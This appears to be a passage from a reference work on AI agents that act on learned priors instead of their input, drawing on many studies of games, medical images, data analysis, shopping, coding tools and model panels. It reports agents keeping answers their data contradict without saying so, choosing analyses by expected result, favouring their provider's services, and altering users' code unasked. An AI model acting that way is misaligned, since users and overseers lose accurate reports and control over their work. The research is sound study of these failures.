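Astra kept track of a game by writing notes in a compact shorthand, covering the positions of objects, the rules it had found, the controls and the next moves. One note from the game wa30 reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the player's position, what it was carrying and its direction. A reader can check each part against the frame. The model could not have known those coordinates from prior knowledge, so correct notes of this kind are strong evidence that it used the grid.

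In another set-up, Astra could run code, and it wrote programs for a maze game with guards, first for finding routes, then for combat and moving patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what it observed. Opus needed this comparison in ka59, where a click that did something other than teleport the character would have contradicted the theory.

Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in the Provider Adapter set-up, which leaves little room for blind trial and error. The foundation has warned that a developer could train a model on many lookalike games, and a high score can't rule that out. Such training could teach a model how to explore, but not where the walls are in a new maze.

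However, the better performance came with a less readable record, because the reasoning that raised the score is hidden from the foundation too. A tester who chooses the Provider Adapter gets a more capable agent but has to rely more on its notes and actions to explain what it did.

### An item from the wrong version of the game

Sometimes a record contains something that the agent cannot have observed. In March 2025, an independent developer, Joel Zhang, began streaming Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as it played Pokémon Blue. In that game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In the later remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, he wants an item called Tea instead. Gemini spent many hours looking for the Tea, which does not exist in Pokémon Blue.

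Gemini couldn't have encountered this item in the game, so the idea almost certainly came from what the model had learned about the remakes. Misreading the images is not a good explanation, because Gemini received most of its information as text from the game's memory and played about as well when Zhang removed the images for part of the game.

The agent's own notes then preserved the mistake. Every 100 turns, the software replaced the recent history with a summary, and Gemini also maintained a list of goals. A false belief recorded in either one came back as input on later turns. Someone who started reading the record halfway through would find the Tea among the goals and might assume that a character had mentioned it. To find the source of a belief, a reader has to go back to its first appearance and check whether any earlier observation supports it.

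For a second run, Gemini was prompted to play as someone new to the game and to ignore what it knew about events and item locations. It avoided several of the earlier mistakes, although the instruction may also have kept it from using correct knowledge in a few important places. The second run took 406.5 hours instead of 813, but Zhang had been changing the software during the first run, so the time saved can't all be attributed to the new prompt.

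Correct details can also reveal a prior when the input doesn't supply them. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on its older puzzles, the prompt contained grids of numbers and did not mention colours. The model's reasoning still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as the benchmark's colour code does. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the model had learned from the puzzles in training.

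### A correct report and a wrong move

A wrong action is not reliable evidence that the agent had a wrong belief. In three cases from the text maze at the start of this reference, gpt-oss-20b walked into a wall that it could correctly report, so a better description of the maze would have given it no new information.

Okcu and colleagues also measured when the model settled on a move by interrupting its reasoning at many points and forcing it to choose a direction. Across 1,276 decisions, the preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, they could also identify the sentence in which the model committed to a move. The preference had nearly always settled before that sentence, typically 523 tokens earlier. The sentence that states a decision is therefore a poor guide to when the model made it.

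Changes in the model's beliefs explained few of the changes in its preferred move. In the part of the data where the researchers also asked six questions about the current state, the preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of any of the answers changed only 14 times.

The model also favored some moves before any reasoning. The move it eventually chose had an average starting probability of 66% when that move was "right", but 14% when it was "up" or "down". The prompt already included the map, and the layout was always the same, so this wasn't purely a habit from training. But it means that reasoning had to shift the probabilities further for some moves than for others.

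Someone reading a failed run can return to the bad action, show the model the same observation, and ask about the fact that should have prevented the action, such as whether there is a wall to the right. If the model can't answer, it may not have perceived the wall. If it answers correctly, the information was available, but it may not have affected the original decision, because a direct question can draw attention to something the model had overlooked.

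However, the model largely followed the written reasoning, even when that reasoning came from a different map. The researchers took reasoning from one decision and attached it to the map from another, where the model had chosen a different move. The model then gave the move that fitted the attached reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and the move it had originally chosen for that map 13% to 17%.

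### How far written reasoning is evidence of looking

When an agent writes "the button says Save" and clicks the button, a reader can ask whether the button does say "Save" and whether reading it led to the click. *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (2025) calls the first perceptual faithfulness and the second behavioural faithfulness. Anyone with the screenshot can check perceptual faithfulness, but behavioural faithfulness depends on the model's internal workings, which a reader can't see.

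*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) splits a model's reasoning into steps that describe the image and steps that draw conclusions. Other vision models then check each description against the image. This method finds correct answers that rest on false descriptions, which an accuracy score would miss. But a judging model that shares the agent's expectations may accept the same mistake.

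A false description doesn't always mean that the model failed to see. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) asked models to find and explain several differences between two pictures. GLM-4.5V scored 92.5% on detecting the differences but 58.3% on the faithfulness of its reasoning. The paper describes some cases in which the model ignored the relevant area and guessed, and others in which it attended to the right area but described it wrongly.

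A phrase like "looking at the image" doesn't show that a model looked, because models write it even when they have received no image. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested what happens when the image is present but the reasoning contradicts it. They took questions that each of ten open models had answered correctly, placed one false sentence at the start of the model's reasoning, such as a wrong colour for a wall, and let the model continue.

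With photographs, the models gave the right answer only 50% of the time after the false sentence, compared with 94% after a neutral one. When a written description replaced the photograph, they recovered from the same false sentence 86% of the time. Even on questions that a model normally answered with more than 99% probability, it recovered only 47.5% of the time, so uncertainty about the picture wasn't the main cause.

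All ten models did worse on photographs when "Looking at the image" was added to the false sentence. For two models tested on photographs, charts and mathematics together, recovery fell from 61% to 44% and from 70% to 55%. The model may treat the phrase as a sign that it has already checked the image.

An agent's notes can come back to it as input rather than as reasoning, which may affect whether it catches errors in them. When Lyu and colleagues moved the false sentence into the user's message, Kimi-VL's recovery on photographs rose from 17% to 64%, while Gemma-4's fell from 84% to 37%. A tester can't assume that a model that catches errors in one place will catch them in the other.

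Traces that don't mention an error are also hard to interpret. In a sample of 3,000 traces, the model used the true fact without ever mentioning the false sentence in more than half of the recoveries. Across all the traces, 742 answers were correct even though the reasoning had settled on the false answer. Measuring attention didn't settle the matter either, because models that accepted the false sentence still attended to the object in question. The results show that a model can follow a wrong sentence even when it has the right picture, but they don't show how often models make such mistakes on their own, because the researchers planted the errors.

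*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) approaches the second question by changing the picture. The researchers removed one object, such as a backpack, and measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers moved:

shift = ½ × Σ |probability before − probability after|

If removing an object changes the probabilities of three answers from 70%, 20% and 10% to 30%, 60% and 10%, the shift is 0.4. Faithful explanations should mention objects that cause large shifts more often than objects that cause small ones. The eight open models' explanations did not do this reliably. Some left out an object that caused a large shift, and others mentioned one that caused almost none. Explanations written after the answer matched the shifts better than reasoning written before it.

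A simpler score in the same study shows how easily such a test can make a model look better than it is. It counts a failure only if removing the object changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention the object. If the answer changes in 5 of 100 pairs, a model that never mentions the object still scores 95%. In a check of 141 pairs, about one in eight had a faulty edit or description. The models were prompted to write these explanations, so the results may not apply to the built-in reasoning of newer models.

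A correct detail in an agent's written steps is better evidence that the agent read the input when a guesser would be unlikely to get that detail right. Suppose an agent that reads a button describes it correctly 95% of the time, and one that guesses is right 90% of the time because the button is typical. A correct description multiplies the odds that the agent read the button by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the agent instead reports a six-digit order number that a guesser would get right once in a million times, the same 95% reading accuracy multiplies the odds by 950,000. The agent almost certainly didn't guess the number, but it could have copied it from the page's code or an earlier note.

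*GroundEval* (2026) judges agents by their observable actions, not their private reasoning. It checks, for example, whether the evidence was visible to the agent and whether the agent verified that something was absent. If an agent reports what a contract says without having opened it, the record alone shows that the claim was not based on that file. If the agent did open the contract, it may still have answered from its prior. To find out, a tester can restore the run to that step, change one figure in the contract and see whether the answer changes.

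## Checking whether wrong guesses lean the same way across tasks

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 invoices and asks what share are in a foreign currency. The correct answer is 5%, with the rest in dollars. An agent that always assumes dollars classifies 95% of the invoices correctly but reports a foreign share of zero. Someone who checked 20 random answers would find one mistake on average, and might not suspect that the agent had missed every foreign invoice.

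An agent that detects 40% of the foreign invoices is right 97% of the time. It reports 20 foreign invoices, or 2%, which is still less than half the true share. Accuracy counts mistakes in either direction alike, but a total depends on how far the mistakes in one direction outnumber those in the other:

| Agent | Foreign taken for dollars | Dollars taken for foreign | Accuracy | Reported foreign share |
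|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always assumes dollars | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
| Detects 40% of foreign invoices | 30 | 0 | 97% | 2% |
| Makes 25 mistakes each way | 25 | 25 | 95% | 5% |
| Misreads 5% of each kind, on average | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95% | 9.5% |

The agent with 25 mistakes each way gets the share exactly right because its mistakes cancel. The agent that misreads 5% of each kind favours neither currency, but it has 19 times as many dollar invoices to misread, so it reports nearly double the true share. Mistakes cancel in a total only if there are equal numbers in each direction, which equal error rates don't guarantee.

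The same applies to amounts. If an agent misreads each of 1,000 amounts by $10, too high or too low at random, the total is typically off by about $316 (10 × √1,000). If every reading is $10 too low, the total is $10,000 too low.

### Good guesses that add up to a wrong total

The agent that always assumes dollars may be guessing as well as it can. If it can't read the currency but knows that 5% of invoices are foreign, "dollars" is the best guess for each invoice. But across 1,000 invoices, these guesses imply that none are foreign, when the agent should expect 50.

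It would get the right total by adding probabilities instead of guesses, since 1,000 × 0.05 is 50. A tester can also correct a reported share after measuring the agent's errors on similar invoices with known currencies:

true share = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of foreign invoices that the agent detects, and f is the share of dollar invoices that it wrongly calls foreign. With s = 40% and f = 0, the formula corrects a reported foreign share of 2% to 5%. For the agent that always assumes dollars, s and f are both zero and the formula gives no answer, because the agent's report contains no information about the true share of foreign invoices.

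A majority vote doesn't solve the problem either. If nine agents have the same prior and miss the same 30 invoices, the vote gives 2%, the same as each agent alone. If their misses are independent, the vote's estimate is even lower, because voting favours the more likely answer, which on a foreign invoice is "dollars". Each agent detects a given foreign invoice with probability 40%, so at least five of the nine detect it only about 27% of the time, and the vote gives about 1.3%.

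Each of the nine agents detects 40% of the invoices that use a foreign currency. Flagging an invoice whenever any agent detects a foreign currency would catch 99% of them if the misses were independent (1 − 0.6⁹), but only 40% if all nine agents missed the same ones.

### How to test for a lean

A tester should start by scoring typical and atypical cases separately. A random sample of 100 invoices contains only about five foreign ones, so picking 50 of each kind is better. The agent that detects 40% of foreign invoices would then score 100% on the dollar invoices and 40% on the foreign ones.

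The tester then counts the errors in each direction. If an agent makes ten errors on the balanced sample, at least nine would go the same way by chance alone about 2% of the time. Where more than two answers are possible, the tester can predict the most common wrong answer and count how many errors match it, as in the tests with five-legged dogs.

The tester can then swap details that should make no difference, such as the names on two datasets, the order of a list or the positions of two products. If the answer changes more often than it does when the tester repeats the question unchanged, the name or position affected it. This works even when there is no right answer, as with many purchases.

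Comparing models helps to find the cause of a lean. If two models lean in different directions on the same material, the material alone can't explain the difference. If all the models lean the same way, they may share a prior, but the input may also be misleading or the answer key wrong.

The remedy also depends on whether the agent read the input correctly. An agent that records a euro invoice as dollars has relied on its prior instead of the invoice, and reading the invoice more carefully could correct the error. An agent that reads two prices correctly and then buys the product in the top row has its facts right but applies a preference that the user may not share. More accurate reading won't change that preference, so the user or developer has to specify how the agent should choose.

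### Diagnoses of pictures that did not exist

When a model has no image, its answers can come only from its prior and the prompt, so repeating a request many times shows which way they lean. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose the user's skin mole, electrocardiogram, brain MRI, chest X-ray or pathology image. The prompt stated that one image was attached, but there was none. They sent each of the five requests 200 times.

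"Normal" and responses without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases taken together were much more common than either. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

Without an image, nobody can mark a single diagnosis as right or wrong, so the lean toward disease shows up only in the distribution of diagnoses. Its cause is uncertain. Published medical images may show disease more often than ordinary ones do, and a request for a "final diagnosis" also suggests that there is something to find. The test doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro finds too much disease in real images. But if a clinic's image uploads failed without warning, the invented reports would tend to send healthy people for urgent care, and generating more reports would not remove this bias.

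Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with and without images, because a model isn't using the images if its distribution of answers hardly changes without them. The two distributions could also match because the patients happen to have the same mix of diseases that the model guesses without images. A tester could rule this out by including a group with a very different mix, such as mostly healthy people.

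### Data analyses that return the expected result

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested whether data-analysis agents report what the data show. They used 18 questions about single-cell biology, such as which gene identifies a type of cell. They prepared three sets of files for each question, one with the evidence intact, one without it, and one with it reversed so that a different answer was right.

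Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When the evidence was reversed, they gave the new answer in 61% of runs and kept the old one in 30%. In one run without the evidence, the agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the dataset, answered PECAM1 anyway as "the only option left", and received full marks from the benchmark.

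Only 41% of runs gave the right answer at first, responded when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. About a fifth of the correct runs kept their answer without the evidence but followed the reversal, as an agent would if it had ruled out the other options. A similar share ignored both changes, as an agent answering from memory would.

Zhang and Li found the best evidence of a prior when they replaced every gene name in ten questions with a meaningless code. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, near chance, while accuracy with data barely changed. With the names replaced, the agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, so they had evidently been able to do the analysis before the names were replaced.

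In most runs where the agent kept the old answer, it never mentioned a conflict, and agents followed reversals only slightly more often when the reversals looked biologically ordinary (67%). A biologist might also distrust data that contradict a textbook, but such distrust seems unlikely to be the main reason agents kept the old answer.

A prior can also influence which analysis an agent chooses. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents identical synthetic data under different labels, in 1,800 runs covering medicine, elections and geopolitics. In the medical task, the agents used 20,000 health records to decide whether an exposure, labelled alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "X", causes throat cancer. When asked beforehand, all four agents rated alcohol the most likely cause and vaccination the least likely.

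The data contained a real harmful effect, which an agent could find by adjusting for patients' characteristics from before the exposure. If the agent also mistakenly adjusted for later medical visits and medication, the effect shrank or vanished. GLM-5.2 found harm in every alcohol run but in only 12% of vaccine runs. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the mistaken adjustment in 6% of alcohol runs and 66% of vaccine runs. After first fitting the right model, it ran an average of about one more command in alcohol runs and 4.5 more in vaccine runs.

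The agents might have thought that vaccine data needed a different adjustment. Yang tested this with a second dataset, in which the exposure had no effect but the same mistake made it appear to have one. GLM-5.2 now made the mistake in 20% of alcohol runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 12%, and neither made it in any vaccine runs. This suggests that they judged the method partly by its result. But the differences were smaller than before, and Claude Opus 4.8 no longer made the mistake under either label. GPT-5.6 Sol never made the mistake in either dataset, although its conclusions depended on the label in the election task.

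Clearer instructions reduced the lean without removing it. With the original dataset, GLM-5.2 found harm in 28% of vaccine runs when the task specified the total effect, and in 46% when the file also marked the later measurements as "post-exposure".

It is reasonable to doubt that a vaccine causes throat cancer, and Bayes' rule allows for that doubt. But someone who asks what a dataset shows needs the same analysis under every label, so that the prior enters only once, at the end. Suppose the prior odds are 4 to 1 against a claim, and each of five independent datasets favours it by 3 to 1. Together, the datasets multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, which makes them about 61 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 98%. If five agents each analyse one dataset and mix in the same prior, each gets odds of 4 to 3 against the claim. All five then report that it is probably false, which is the best guess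 from any one dataset with that prior.

Users can also introduce a prior through the prompt. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents given opposing beliefs reported different, often opposite, conclusions from the same data. By contrast, in a physics task in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), all five agents rejected a false expectation once their data contradicted it, although one went on to defend a different claim that its own data contradicted. An expectation in the prompt may be easier to question than one the model learned in training.

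### Shopping agents and the top row

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They created 500 scenarios for each of eight product categories and randomly varied the products' positions, badges, prices, ratings and review counts. The agent had to choose something suitable for a typical person.

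The table shows how a single change would affect a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The last row is calculated from the study's estimates.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Bottom row to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |

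For two of the three models, moving a product up a row helped it more than a better rating did. The positions were random, so they contained no information about quality. In a real shop that lists the best matches first, preferring higher rows could be useful. But the models also favoured different columns: GPT-4.1 the first, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two.

The agents seem to have applied a position preference after reading the page. They responded to small differences in ratings, and the position effects remained when the researchers replaced the page with a ranked text list, so poor visual perception doesn't explain the effects. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a tester needs to repeat the test when the model changes.

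The evidence on brands is weaker. With positions shuffled, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other models chose it about 25% of the time. But the watches also differed in price, features and reviews. Swapping the brand names between two listings would isolate the effect of the name.

### Coding agents' default tools

When a developer asks a coding agent for "payments" or "a database", the agent often picks the product. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, sent Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests in real repositories without naming any tools. According to Amplifying's *Tech Directory*, which lists the results, the agent chose Stripe in 64 of 70 responses about payments and GitHub Actions in 152 of 162 about automated testing and release. Its most common choice overall was to write the feature itself, which it did in 12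 of the 20 categories. A follow-up, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, found that Claude Fable used outside vendors less than any earlier model.

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) compared eight older models' code with reference solutions. The models used NumPy in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did without it, but the prompt required some external library, and code can differ from the reference and still be good. For projects that needed high performance, the models chose Python 58% of the time and never chose Rust, which is better suited to such work. These figures don't show that any choice was wrong, because popular tools are often good ones. However, the tools the models recommended when asked did not reliably predict the ones they used, which suggests habit more than judgement.

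Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested whether models prefer services from the companies behind them. They gave models 20 programming tasks that services from several providers could handle. To account for each service's general popularity, they subtracted the rate at which three models with no ties to those providers chose it. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services 18.8 percentage points more often than the unaffiliated models did when writing single pieces of code, and 39.2 points more often as an agent building a ten-file project. All seven affiliated models tested as agents leaned towards their own provider, even when the prompt listed the alternatives in rotating order. The study doesn't establish why, and a model might have seen more of its own provider's documentation.

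When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, it also chose Google 90.3% of the time in later files with unrelated functions. A tester who counted those choices as independent would overstate the evidence, because one early default can determine most of the later ones.

An agent with a strong default can still follow evidence against it. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), four coding agents chose between equivalent ways of writing the same code. In repositories without an example to follow, they made the same default choice in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing code did the opposite, they followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs. By contrast, *The Invisible Hand* (2025) reports that models sometimes altered a user's working code to add a preferred provider's service that the user had not requested.

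Out-of-date version numbers are a different problem, because the agent can look up the latest version. These errors lean towards the past, since a model can't have learned of releases after its training. *YUL* (2026) describes software that blocks an outdated version and reports the current one. With it, Claude Opus 5.5 ended on the latest release in 39 of 42 runs that had started with an old version, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 52 of 54. The agents mostly lacked the current version number and used it once they had it.

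### Different models with the same mistakes

Using several models protects against a shared lean only if the models make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth can be estimated as

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

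where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these shared errors, the models wrongly answered "contradiction", which was the right answer to only 16.5% of all items. Some of the "errors" may be defensible, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people and the sample included many items on which people disagreed. Even so, agreement among all nine models was much weaker evidence than it appeared.

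Other subjects show the same pattern. On questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Using more accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

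When some models get a question wrong, another often gets it right, but a majority vote is a poor way to find out which one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found no question that all 52 models got wrong among 130 graduate-level science questions, although all 17 models tried on a mathematics test got the same 5.2% of problems wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

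shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both error rates are 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces shared errors to 4.2%. One of the paper's tests read the models' judgements from their internal activity. In that test, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. A more accurate second model may therefore help more than one from a different company.

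Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. The tester gives two models a pair of claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "this invoice is in dollars" and "this invoice is in a foreign currency". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But an agent that always assumes dollars will accept the first claim and reject the second every time, so the check won't detect its assumption.

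Letting agents discuss a question may not help either. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), the group's majority view usually matched the answer the underlying model gave alone, even when the agents started with different evidence.

### When a lean is acceptable

An agent should sometimes lean towards the less harmful mistake, as in the earlier example of keeping a file that is probably useless. Let M be the loss from missing a disease and F the loss from a false alarm. An agent that believes a patient has the disease with probability p should raise the alarm when

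p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the agent should flag any patient whose chance of having the disease is above 1/51, or about 2%. Suppose 100 patients each have a 10% chance. Flagging them all produces about 90 false alarms, a loss of 90. Flagging nobody would be right for about 90 patients but miss about ten cases, a loss of 500. Flagging everyone is the better policy, even though it is right for only about 10% of patients and its mistakes all lean the same way, toward false alarms.

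This lean is only in the agent's decisions, so the agent should still report a 10% chance for each patient. Otherwise, someone could mistake 100 alarms for 100 cases. Its alarms should also depend on the evidence and stop when a scan brings the probability below 2%. The diagnoses Gemini 3 Pro gave for missing images did not depend on evidence in this way, since no scan could have changed them.

The losses that justify a lean also have to be the user's. A developer may be happy with a familiar library because colleagues can maintain it, but few shoppers gain anything from an agent's preference for the top row. The company could lose a lot if it paid an invoice for 100,000 yen as $100,000, so it might want the agent to flag every invoice whose currency is in doubt. The agent would then report too many foreign invoices, so the company should calculate the foreign share only after someone has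 checked the flagged ones.

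## Getting an agent to check the input before it acts

A developer whose agent guesses too often can change its prompt, have software check its actions, retrain the model or improve the observations it receives. Changing the prompt is the easiest of these but has had the least success so far.

### Telling the agent to trust the screen

An instruction can work well when the agent only has to answer a question. Telling GPT-5.4 to treat the screenshot as authoritative greatly reduced how often it repeated false code. Zhang and colleagues also tried marking the code as possibly out of date, which worked about as well and lowered the rate from 55% to 8% of web probes.

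Clicks were much harder to change. Zhang and colleagues tested an instruction and two software checks against no remedy, using the same simple web tasks and four open models. In some tasks the list of elements gave the target a false label, and in others it included an element that wasn't on the screen.

| Remedy | Clicked the falsely labelled element | Errors with false labels | Clicked the absent element | Errors with absent elements | Extra queries per action |
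|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93–98% | 96–100% | 69–95% | 76–99% | 0 |
| Instruction to trust the screenshot | 92–97% | 95–100% | 63–95% | 73–99% | 0 |
| Refuse unsupported clicks | 22–38% | 96–100% | 0% | 79–99% | 1 |
| Look again after a failed check | 28–43% | 56–75% | 3–7% | 46–66% | 1.8–2.0 |

The instruction probably failed because an agent that trusted the screenshot still had to pick a number from a list with false labels.

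Instructions can also backfire. As described earlier, telling models to rely on the visual evidence made them more likely to describe pictures they had never received. On pictures of altered animals and objects, telling models to ignore their expectations or watch for changes raised accuracy by only two to four points.

### Refusing the click or looking again

Both software checks start with the element that the agent wants to click. The simpler one, which Zhang and colleagues call a certificate, refuses the click if the screenshot doesn't support it. The other, called a consistency gate, looks for a better target. Suppose the user wants to click "Export". The screen shows "Save" on the left and "Export" on the right, but the list has the two labels the wrong way round. The gate then works like this:

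1. The agent chooses entry 1, the left button, because the list calls it "Export".
2. The software crops the screenshot around entry 1. The crop shows "Save".
3. The model looks at the crop and reports that it doesn't show "Export". The certificate would refuse the click at this point.
4. The gate goes through the elements on the screen until the model finds one whose pixels show "Export". This is entry 2.
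5. The software clicks entry 2.

If the first crop had shown "Export", the software would have clicked it straight away.

The certificate stopped every click on an absent element in the web tasks. It also blocked 59% to 77% of the actions with false labels, but the agent then did not complete those tasks, so the error rate did not change. The certificate blocked some good clicks too, so when the labels were correct, the error rate rose from 1% or less to between 6% and 10% on the web tasks, and to as much as 48% on Android.

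False refusals matter a lot if conflicts are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 clicks involve a false label. At the web rates, the certificate would block six to eight of those 10 clicks, but about 60 to 100 of the other 990 would fail, mostly because the certificate blocked them.

The gate reduced the error rate by 24 to 44 percentage points when the labels were false and changed it by at most 4 points when they were correct. At least 56% of the clicks with false labels still went wrong. The gate did worse on crowded Android screens, where errors fell by 3 to 28 points and each action needed 3.3 to 5.5 extra queries. It also relies on the list's coordinates, so it isn't designed to catch an entry with the wrong position.

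Many of the remaining errors come from the crop check itself. Comparing results with the certificate to results with no remedy suggests that the models accepted roughly 22% to 40% of the falsely labelled targets even when they saw the crop. In the earlier test of beliefs, the same models chose the correct label from a crop more than 90% of the time. That test used different pages, but it suggests that the check might improve if the model read the text in the crop and ordinary code compared it with the goal, since a question like "Does this show Export?" may bias the model toward answering yes.

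Whether to refuse or look again depends on the losses. With false labels, the certificate left Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 23% wrong clicks and 77% refusals. The gate left it with 56% wrong clicks and no refusals. If a wrong click loses L and a refusal loses R, the certificate is better when

0.23 × L + 0.77 × R < 0.56 × L

which means that R is less than about 43% of L. An agent that is about to delete a folder should therefore refuse, since asking the user is far cheaper than losing the files. For a link that the user can easily back out of, looking again makes more sense. (This leaves out the certificate's false refusals, which count against it when conflicts are rare.)

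An agent can also choose the right button but click in the wrong place. BAMI, a method for correcting bias in how models locate elements on a screen, raised accuracy from 51.9% to 57.8%, which removes about an eighth of the misses. It should help an agent that has read the screen correctly, but not one that has chosen the wrong button.

### Comparing the answer with a blind one

A blind run can also serve as a check while the agent is working. Asadi and colleagues propose comparing a model's answer with the one it gives without the image. If the two hardly differ, the answer may not depend on the image.

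Their companion project, AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026), uses this idea in a system that interprets heart recordings, ultrasound and MRI. Each kind of input has its own small model, and a coordinating program checks their answers in three steps:

1. It rephrases the question in three ways, sends each version to the model separately and compares the answers.
2. It sends the question without the image. If the model answers with similar confidence, the program flags the response.
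3. It computes a confidence score from how well the rephrased answers agree and how far the answer changes without the image. If the score is low, the system refuses to answer or adds a warning.

AshleyLab reports that the system never described a missing image as if it were there, while GPT-5 Thinking did so about 38% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think about 35%. According to Asadi and colleagues, the separate models still did this about as often as leading general models, and the checks brought the rate to zero without lowering diagnostic accuracy. However, the protocol needs at least four model calls per question. A system could also easily reach zero by refusing too often, so anyone adopting such a check should measure how many good answers it blocks.

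Comparing answers with and without the input can wrongly flag typical cases. Suppose 800 of 1,000 heart recordings are normal, and the model always answers "normal" without the recording. Even if it read every recording correctly, its answer would be the same both ways for those 800, so a program that compared only the answers would flag them all. Comparing confidence helps if the model becomes less sure without the recording, as it should.

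A changed answer doesn't prove that the model read the image correctly either, since it may have used the image and misread it. For a screen agent, it seems best to treat an unchanged action as a reason to look closer, such as with a crop check, and to reserve the extra calls for actions that are hard to undo.

### Training a robot to use its instruction

Run-time checks add work to every action. Training could instead make the model rely more on its input, as the penalty for ignoring the task did for Qwen3-8B.

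Lian and colleagues designed LangForce for robots that choose their movements from the scene and neglect the written instruction. They start from Bayes' rule, where v is the camera view, ℓ the instruction and a the action:

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(ℓ | a, v) × p(a | v) / p(ℓ | v)

The left side is the probability that the robot takes action a, given the view and the instruction. On the right, p(a | v) is the prior, the probability of the action in this scene whatever the instruction. The other two terms compare how well one could guess the instruction from the scene and the action with how well one could guess it from the scene alone.

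Suppose a scene allows two equally likely tasks, putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove, so the probability of each instruction given the scene, p(ℓ | v), is 0.5. Half of the recorded movements go to the drawer, and seeing one of them makes the drawer instruction 98% likely. Given that instruction, the robot should move to the drawer with probability 0.98 × 0.5/0.5, or 98%. If the scene allowed only the drawer task, both probabilities of the instruction would be 1, and the formula would reduce to the prior, which is the probability of the movement given the scene alone.

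LangForce therefore tries to increase this quantity:

log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

It is zero when the action gives no information about the instruction beyond what the scene gives. In the drawer example it is log(0.98/0.5), or about 0.67.

To predict movements both with and without the instruction using one model, the researchers add 64 trainable tokens that pass information to the part of the network that moves the robot. The model can use only earlier input, so these tokens contain information from the view alone if they come before the instruction, and can contain information from both if they come after it. The model is trained on both predictions, but the robot uses only the one with the instruction when it operates, so the view-only prediction adds no computation then.

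| Test | Same base model without LangForce | With LangForce |
|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks unlike the training scenes | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| RoboCasa, 24 simulated tabletop tasks | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| LIBERO Goal, several tasks in the same scene | 97.4% | 99.4% |
| Picking up vegetables with a real arm | 59.2% | 80.8% |
| Picking up a block of an unseen colour with a real arm | 2 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

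Adding only the 64 tokens raised the SimplerEnv score to 57.5%, and training the original model to predict the instruction from the scene raised it to 56.9%. So most of the gain came from the rest of the method.

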